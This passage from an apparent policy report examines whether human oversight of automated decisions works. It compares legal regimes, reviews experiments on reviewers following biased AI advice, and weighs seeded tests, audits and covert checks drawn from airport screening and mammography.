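| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | In force for federal departments since 2019 | A human must make the final decision in the two highest-impact categories |
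| California's privacy regulations on automated decisions | In force, with a compliance deadline of 1 January 2027 for existing uses | Human involvement exempts a business from the rules, and a human appeal can replace the right to opt out |

Under the GDPR, a company can make a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the outcome. European data protection authorities apply much the same test of human involvement as Britain's ICO, and add that the human should consider all the relevant data.

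Courts have applied this test by looking at what people actually did. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform for suspected fraud, and found that human involvement had been little more than symbolic. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score calculated for lenders by SCHUFA, a German credit agency, is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

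The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder for a lender to avoid the rules on automated decisions by employing a loan officer who nearly always follows the score. Even an officer who has good reasons to follow a very accurate score may not count as human involvement. That drawback seems acceptable, because the applicant then gets the right to an explanation and to challenge the decision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR, partly to make automated decisions for contracts easier. The AI amendments that became law in July 2026 did not change the GDPR.

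**Canada** bases its requirements on the consequences of the decision. A department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the score places the system in one of four impact levels. Systems at the lower two levels may decide without direct human involvement, but those at the upper two must have specific points for people to intervene, and a human must make the final decision. The department publishes its assessment, and outside experts review systems above the lowest level.

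This avoids spending reviewers' time on trivial decisions, and publication lets outsiders challenge a score that looks too low. But the directive does not appear to require evidence that the official making the final decision corrects the system's errors. The official could make each final decision in a few seconds, like a doctor signing an insurer's denials.

**California's** rules cover businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. The rules don't apply if a human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Otherwise, people can generally opt out of the technology, unless the business lets them appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

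The definition is good, and clearer than anything in Article 26. But a business that declares that its reviewers meet it no longer has to tell people about the technology under these rules, which gives businesses a strong incentive to make that declaration. The people best placed to complain about a nominal reviewer may therefore never learn that software was used.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

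In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies from around the world that prescribe such oversight. He found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by automation, others stress that officials keep discretion to depart from the algorithm, and a third group requires the human's input to be meaningful, for example by calling for training or explanations.

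The first of Green's two objections is that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and often make the outcome less fair when they use their discretion. Explanations and training have not reliably fixed this.

The second objection is that an agency can adopt a flawed tool it could not otherwise have defended, because a human is supposed to catch the errors. When the tool harms someone, the vendor can point to the official who made the final decision, and the agency can point to its policy. Green concludes that human oversight rules give a false sense of security and legitimise tools that governments should perhaps not use at all.

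In *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case, a defendant objected that the judge at his sentencing had seen a risk score whose method was a trade secret. The state's Supreme Court allowed such scores, partly because they could not determine the sentence and the judge kept discretion, although nobody had measured how well judges correct them. The court also required written warnings about the scores' limitations.

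### Whether overseers correct bad recommendations

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the largest recent test of human oversight. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some saw recommendations from a system that discriminated by gender, and others from one designed to be fair. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory recommendations as the fair ones, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The fair system led to less biased choices, although participants' own prejudices still had some effect.

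In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and many wanted guidance on when to override. Many did not regard correcting discrimination as their job, a problem that neither an override button nor a warning about automation bias would fix.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when 528 people chose between job candidates of different races with simulated AI recommendations. Without the AI, or with an unbiased one, participants chose candidates from each group at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Because they chose fairly on their own, a check of their qualifications or attitudes would have wrongly predicted good oversight.

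Other experiments are less discouraging. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three studies in the Netherlands on whether people follow a prediction despite warning signs from another source. Participants in the first two studies (605 and 904 people) were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. In the second study, they were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

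The third study, of 1,345 civil servants, found no such selective pattern. It took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly through a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, awareness can work, though a national scandal is a much stronger lesson than a training module, and the effect may fade.

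All these experiments used invented cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of nearly 1,900 real cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, which were randomly assigned so that the judge deciding on bail either saw an algorithm's risk assessment or did not. Seeing it did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, but the algorithm alone would have made worse decisions than the judge.

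The Wisconsin result counts against a broad reading of Green's first objection, since the judge clearly contributed something. But it supports a narrower reading, that a human may decide well without being good at spotting when a particular recommendation is wrong. Oversight rules depend on the human's ability to spot those errors.

### Making agencies prove that oversight works

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision in question and support any proposed human oversight with empirical evidence. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. If no evidence showed that caseworkers could catch the algorithm's mistakes, the agency could not count their oversight as a safeguard.

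One objection is that such studies need a lot of expertise and money, as Langer and colleagues stress. Small organisations, such as schools or small companies, would struggle to run them. Cost is a weaker excuse for a national benefits office, which could test a few dozen caseworkers for much less than it would spend on the software. A provider could also run one study for many similar customers, as long as each customer's reviewers had roughly the same time and training as those in the study.

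Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) offers a different reply. Laux agrees that overseers are unreliable, because they may lack competence or have bad incentives. But democracies have long relied on fallible officials by building distrust into their institutions, and he proposes doing the same for AI oversight. His principles include making overseers justify their decisions, limiting how long they serve and having more than one person decide. These measures could reduce the damage from a careless reviewer, though each would need testing. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a second reviewer with the same loyalty to the company might well have approved the same discriminatory recommendation.

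A human can also be valuable without correcting many errors. Someone refused a benefit may want an official to listen, explain the decision and take responsibility for it. Green's evidence does not count against that role. These needs are a reason to give people a hearing, but they cannot justify using a tool that is often wrong.

The AI Act leaves room for part of Green's proposal, because Article 14 already requires systems that people can oversee "effectively". A market surveillance authority could ask a provider for any evidence that overseers catch errors. But the authority would have trouble penalising a provider that had none, unless the final standard on human oversight requires providers to test this.

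## What the checks measure and what would show that the fallback works

The last column of this table marks whether the best evidence so far counts for a working fallback, counts against it, or is missing.

| Arrangement | Role of the human | Who reports | What the regulator sees | Attention or error-catching measured? | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety drivers in Arizona | Watches the road | Nobody had to | Nothing before the crash | Uber had cameras but seldom checked the footage | Against: Uber's driver looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving |
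| California's staged permits | Test driver, later remote staff | The company | Certificates, safety case, failures and stranded cars | No | Missing: nobody counts the faults a driver misses |
| Remote assistants | Answers the car's requests | The company | Training and staffing plans; more after an incident | Waymo scores its own staff but has not published an error rate | Against, in two incidents: a wrong answer about a school bus and long waits in a power cut |
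| Level 3 cars | Takes over on demand | The manufacturer | Approval file, track tests, critical incidents | Availability only | Mixed: most simulator drivers took over in seconds but drove unsteadily for longer |
| Drone observers | Watches the sky | The operator | A written application and few flights | No | Missing for observers on the ground |
| Clinical decision support | Reviews advice before treating | Nobody has to | Labels, advertising, voluntary complaints | No | Against, in experiments: wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists |
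| Insurance denials | Signs each medical denial | The insurer | Policies, case files, response times | Not required, though computers can log review time | Against: Cigna's documents gave an average of 1.2 seconds a claim, which Cigna disputes |
| Utah's AI renewals | Approves each renewal | Doctronic | Agreement rates and sample cases | Agreement only | Missing: nobody has published how many errors the doctors catch |
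| EU AI Act | Oversees a high-risk system | The provider assesses itself | Documents, on request | Not required | Missing in practice; against in an experiment on hiring and lending |

### Where the evidence came from

Most of these arrangements rely on declarations, which work reasonably well for establishing that the human is present and qualified. But a company cannot certify in advance that its safety driver will be paying attention.

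Reports and logs cover what people do on the job, but they mostly record problems that somebody noticed. This limits both California's failure reports and Utah's agreement rate.

Inspectors could fill some of these gaps by watching people work, but they mainly read documents. Of the nine sets of rules, only the rules for Level 3 cars require sensors that monitor the human, and those sensors show only that the driver could respond. None of the nine requires a seeded test.

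The most damaging evidence in the table came from outside the routine checks. Crash investigators reviewed Uber's footage, journalists obtained Cigna's internal documents, and researchers ran the experiments on radiologists and recruiters. Investigators and journalists usually get involved after something has gone wrong, so their cases show that a fallback can fail badly, but not how often it does.

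Where the table entry is "missing", the humans may be doing an excellent job. Nobody has shown that drone observers overlook aircraft or that Utah's doctors approve dangerous renewals. A regulator needs a measurement before it can judge them, and logs showing that doctors spend about a second on each file would be enough for it to act.

### Why agreement rates mislead

Suppose an AI makes a wrong recommendation in 2% of cases. A reviewer who approves everything agrees with it 100% of the time, while a perfect reviewer agrees 98% of the time.

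Real reviewers also question some correct recommendations, because competent doctors disagree about tests, doses and how much information is enough. The table assumes that two of the reviewers question 5% of the correct recommendations.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations caught | Agreement rate | Expected disagreements in 250 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | None | 100% | 0 |
| Perfect | All | 98% | 5 |
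| Questions 5% of correct cases, misses every error | None | 95.1% | 12 |
| Questions 5% of correct cases, catches every error | All | 93.1% | 17 |

The least useful reviewer gets the highest score. The last two reviewers have very different effects on patients, but their disagreement counts differ by only five, and chance alone would often change either count by four.

Utah's target for Legion Health, that doctors agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, is a reasonable test of the AI but a poor test of the doctors, because a doctor who agreed with every recommendation without reading it would pass. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now expects a baseline of how often humans disagree with each other. This helps to show whether the AI's recommendations are unusual, but not whether the reviewers caught the bad ones.

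A high agreement rate can still be a warning sign. According to Data Protection Report (2019), the ICO advised organisations that year to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. Reviewers who agree often because the system is good can therefore avoid being flagged by showing that they assessed its output.

The alarm is much more useful if the regulator has an independent estimate of the system's error rate. At an error rate of 2%, a reviewer who catches every error has less than a 5% chance of going 150 cases without an objection, and would almost never approve 1,000 in a row. But the estimate has to come from the same kind of cases that the reviewer sees, since a reviewer who gets only easy cases should object less often.

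### What seeded tests add

A seeded test solves the main problem with agreement rates, because the tester knows which recommendations are wrong and can count how many the human caught.

If a reviewer's true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching all 59 planted errors would be 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. Catching all 59 therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a miss rate below 5%. If the reviewer misses one, the test needs 93 planted errors in total to support the same conclusion.

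A clean record without planted errors is much weaker evidence that the fallback works. If 250 cases pass with no harmful error, the true rate of harmful errors could still be about 1.2%, because a service with that rate would have 250 clean cases in a row about one time in twenty. This estimate also assumes that somebody would have noticed the harm. The record covers the human and the AI together, so an excellent AI could produce it while the human did nothing.

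Suppose the AI errs in 2% of cases and the reviewer misses 5% of those errors. Then one case in 1,000 goes wrong. To support a rate that low without planting errors, a regulator would need an expert to check about 3,000 cases and find that no error got through.

Gaube and colleagues note that effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. A seeded test can cover all three if the tester follows each case to the end. For example, a remote assistant might spot a hazard in a recording but be unable to stop the car.

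The planted errors must be mixed with enough ordinary work that the doctors don't notice them. If Utah planted 59 bad renewals among 250 real ones, nearly one case in five would be planted, and the doctors would soon notice. Among 2,250 real renewals, the number needed for nine drug groups, about one case in 39 would be planted. The result would then measure how the doctors perform as a group across all the drugs, and would reveal little about any one doctor or about blood thinners in particular.

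A fair test also has to count how often the reviewer rejects correct cases. Otherwise someone who rejects everything gets full marks.

The choice of planted errors also matters, because some kinds are much harder to catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a test of AI models as checkers of clinical notes. One common method scored a note below its correct version 89% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 57% of the time when a fact was missing, barely better than chance. Humans may not have the same weakness, but a test made up entirely of wrong doses would not show whether a doctor notices a missing kidney test.

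Even a simple exercise can show whether human reviewers catch errors. Medical Economics reported on a study in which primary care physicians handled AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients. All but one sent at least one reply that contained an error.

### False threat images at airports

Airport security has worked on this problem for years, because bag screeners rarely see a real bomb. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener then gets feedback on whether they reported it. At many European airports, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

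The inserted images may also make screeners better at the job. They make threats less rare and provide the kind of feedback that helped the watchers in Mackworth's experiments but is almost never available in real work.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, examined how convincing the images are. Screeners at the airport they studied caught 88% of them. The researchers had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images and, after correcting for the extra missed images in the sample, found that 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the software had placed an object so that it seemed to cut through the heel of a shoe. Others showed a threat where no attacker would hide one, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

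Screeners judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the software had put the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it had put the threat inside a bag.

Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how well screeners would detect real threats. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, all the misses came from the other 66%, and the hit rate for realistic images was about 82%, only six points below the overall 88%. This rough lower limit does not account for attackers who hide a weapon better than the software does.

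The scores are more trustworthy for comparing people, since screeners who do well on the projected images also tend to do well on a certification test. A regulator could therefore use a slightly artificial seeded test to find a company's weakest reviewers, while assuming that the company's overall score overstates its real performance.

### Undercover tests at checkpoints

In a covert test, a person carries a fake weapon or bomb through a real checkpoint. This tests the equipment and the procedures, including the search of a passenger's body, as well as the screener.

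The results in the United States have been poor, although the official figures are classified. Bumgardner (2019), in *Identifying, Resolving, and Preventing Vulnerabilities in TSA's Security Operations*, told Congress that all four rounds of covert tests by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general since 2014 had found vulnerabilities at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). The causes included complacency, vague procedures and limited technology. In 2017, Good Morning America recalled that ABC News had reported a 95% failure rate in 2015. For the 2017 tests, Fortune (2017) repeated an unnamed source's estimate of about 80%. Both figures were leaked, and neither separates screeners' mistakes from machine errors.

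The TSA also runs its own covert tests, and the results can depend on who does the testing. In one programme, teams from headquarters and teams of local airport staff ran the same scenarios. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) analysed more than 15,000 of these tests. At passenger checkpoints, the local teams recorded higher detection rates than the headquarters teams in each of three six-month periods, and the gap exceeded the TSA's limit for reliable results. For checked baggage, the gap was within that limit.

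Screeners passed every local test that GAO's auditors watched, but failed many of those run by headquarters. The auditors saw some likely reasons for the difference when they visited. At one airport, the official in charge of the local tests stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, a screener said staff often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. The TSA had been reporting the local detection rates to the White House budget office as a measure of performance.

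A separate TSA inspection office took more care:

- It picked airports at random and told the local security director only just before the tests began.
- Its testers went through several checkpoints at the same time and left after the first round, before word could spread.
- They had prepared stories about their trips and used standard fake weapons.
- The office excluded results from screeners who had already seen the same item in a test.

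These precautions would be easy to use in a remote assistance centre or an insurer's review department. The local teams' results are also a reason for caution about letting a permit holder test its own staff, even when nobody intends to cheat.

A good test achieves little if nobody acts on the results. GAO found that TSA inspectors had submitted nine vulnerabilities since 2015 to a new process for fixing them, and that none had been formally resolved by September 2018. In March 2026, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that the Department of Homeland Security had restricted a key finding from the latest covert tests to 13 people. The list left out the TSA's leadership, and the agency had not formally responded nearly five months after the report. Secrecy is easier to justify in airport security than in most fields, because published weaknesses could help an attacker. Publishing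 test results about an insurer's doctors or a robotaxi company's assistants would present no comparable danger.

### Hidden cancers and test sets

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes a seeded test in a working clinic. Over nine months, the researchers inserted 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 normal ones into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital. The radiologists had agreed to take part but did not know which cases were inserted, and none reported recognising one. If a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on an inserted case, the system revealed that it was a test.

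The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Nine months after the last inserted case, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session. Half of the cases showed cancer, and the radiologists knew they were in a study. They missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic.

Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to rarity. Cancer appears in about 0.3% of ordinary screening mammograms, and the inserted cases raised this only to about 1%. People who rarely find what they are looking for become less inclined to report it and stop searching sooner. The clinic and the laboratory also differed in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. The size of the gap matters more to a regulator than its cause, because an announced test could make reviewers look more than twice as good as they are at work.

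The study's samples were also too small to measure miss rates precisely. With 50 cancers, the clinic's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. Each radiologist saw only about eight inserted cases, roughly four of them with cancer, so a radiologist who caught all four could still have a true miss rate of more than 50%.

Inserting the cases was laborious because the researchers had to invent names and records, match them to the images and keep the results out of the official files. Evans and colleagues suggest that a hospital could do this routinely to audit its readers. If each review takes three minutes, reading 59 planted cases takes about three hours of staff time, so most of the work is in building believable cases.

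The UK uses a cheaper and more open test. Every breast screening reader there must take part in a scheme called PERFORMS (Chen, James and colleagues, *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening*, 2023). Twice a year it offers a set of 60 cases with more difficult cancers than ordinary screening contains. Because false alarms were increasing, the organisers added an optional set in 2021 to help readers recognise features that do not need further investigation.

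The scores are somewhat related to performance in real screening. *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual’s PERFORMS data?* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores of 447 readers with three years of their screening results. Readers who found many cancers with few false alarms in practice had higher test scores than those who did badly on both measures. Scores also reflect experience. In *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers* (Chen, 2016), 59 new readers detected about 72% of the cancers in one test set, compared with 86% for experienced readers.

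A smaller study gives a reason to watch false alarms as well. Among the 41 readers in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, those who caught more cancers in the test tended to improve more in their real detection rate. But the readers who improved most also tended to raise more false alarms in the test, so some of the gain may have come from a greater readiness to call patients back.

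An open test set can identify someone who lacks the skill to do the job, but it can't show whether a skilled person stays attentive when nothing has gone wrong for weeks. A regulator could reasonably use an open test for qualification and hidden cases to check attention.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it can reveal | How it can mislead | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded tests | The share of known errors that people catch | The planted errors are too easy or too recognisable | Building realistic cases |
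| Random audits of logs | Whether reviewers opened the files and decided correctly | The auditor sees only what the company recorded | Independent experts' time |
| Minimum time per case | Reviews too short to be real | People wait before they click | Slower work on easy cases |
| Disclosure of intervention rates | Workload and sudden changes | Companies count differently or discourage interventions | Low, once there is a common definition |
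| Drills for mass failure | The longest wait when everyone needs help at once | A company adds staff for an announced drill | Staff time and some disruption |
| Proof before the permit | Whether the human catches errors before the public depends on it | The company picks its best people, and attention later declines | Delay and research expertise |

Random audits are probably the best addition to seeded tests, because they can find mistakes that nobody thought to plant. But they are an inefficient way to measure how many errors a reviewer catches, because most of the files sampled contain no error. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, an audit of 300 files will include only about six wrong ones. The auditor should judge each file before seeing the reviewer's answer. In its checklist, the ICO asks organisations to document the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance in their test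 plan, which makes it harder to explain away a bad result. It also suggests returning to manual review if performance falls below the tolerance.

A minimum time is the weakest of these remedies, because a reviewer can let the time pass without reading. Disclosing intervention rates is more useful, but a published league table would reward companies whose staff intervene less, and a safety driver who knows this may hesitate to intervene. Regulators could avoid some of that pressure by collecting the rates in confidence, at least until they understand what a normal rate is.

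Drills suit remote assistants best, because their worst failures come when many cars need help at once. A regulator could choose an hour, have the company send its assistants recorded requests at three times the usual rate, and measure the longest wait. Because the requests are recorded, no car would have to stop in a junction. Officials should give almost no notice, as the TSA's inspectors do. None of the nine arrangements appears to require such a drill, although the staffing calculation for robotaxis suggests that a drill would be more informative than a headcount.

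Green proposes that agencies show evidence for human oversight before they rely on it, and regulators could require the same of companies before granting a permit. California already makes companies drive a set number of miles before they remove the safety driver, but it sets no comparable test for the remote staff who take over the role. Langer and colleagues add that experiments could compare oversight designs, such as having reviewers record their own opinion before or after they see the AI's.

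Testing the human fallback only at the start would not be enough, because Uber's award-winning driver in Tempe would very likely have passed. Testing has to continue after the permit is granted, when the job has become dull.

### When the system is safer than the human

One argument against heavy checking is that human reviewers also introduce errors. Suppose an AI errs in 20 of every 1,000 cases and a reviewer catches 14 of those errors. If the reviewer also wrongly overturns 5% of the correct recommendations, that creates 49 errors. The review is worthwhile only if an error it prevents is, on average, at least 3.5 times as harmful as one it creates.

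Suppose the AI improves until it errs once in 1,000 cases, and the reviewer stays the same. The review then prevents fewer than one error per 1,000 cases and creates about 50, so each error it prevents would have to be about 70 times as harmful as each one it creates for the review to do more good than harm. A regulator that required more training, reviewers and tests would be directing money to the less reliable part of the arrangement. Patients and passengers would also wait longer for a service that might be safer than the current one. The Swedish mammography trial, which did at least as well with fewer human readings, supports part of this argument.

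How many unnecessary interventions are acceptable depends on what an intervention does. When a doctor in Utah asks for a laboratory result before approving a renewal, the patient usually loses a little time. When a clinician mistakenly overturns an insurer's automated denial, the insurer loses money, while a wrong denial may leave a patient without treatment. In cases like these, it can be right to accept many unnecessary interventions for each serious error caught.

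The argument also needs evidence that the system is safer in the cases the human would handle. An average can hide the situations for which the regulator wanted a fallback. A figure for ordinary days would have given little warning of how Waymo's cars would fare in San Francisco's power cut.

Regulators can require more checking when the risk is higher. A company might run a thorough seeded test at the start, repeat a smaller one each year, and test again after a major change to the software. If the human prevents very little harm in these tests, the regulator can remove the condition instead of keeping someone in place to take the blame. It can then require more of the system itself, as California does with driverless cars.
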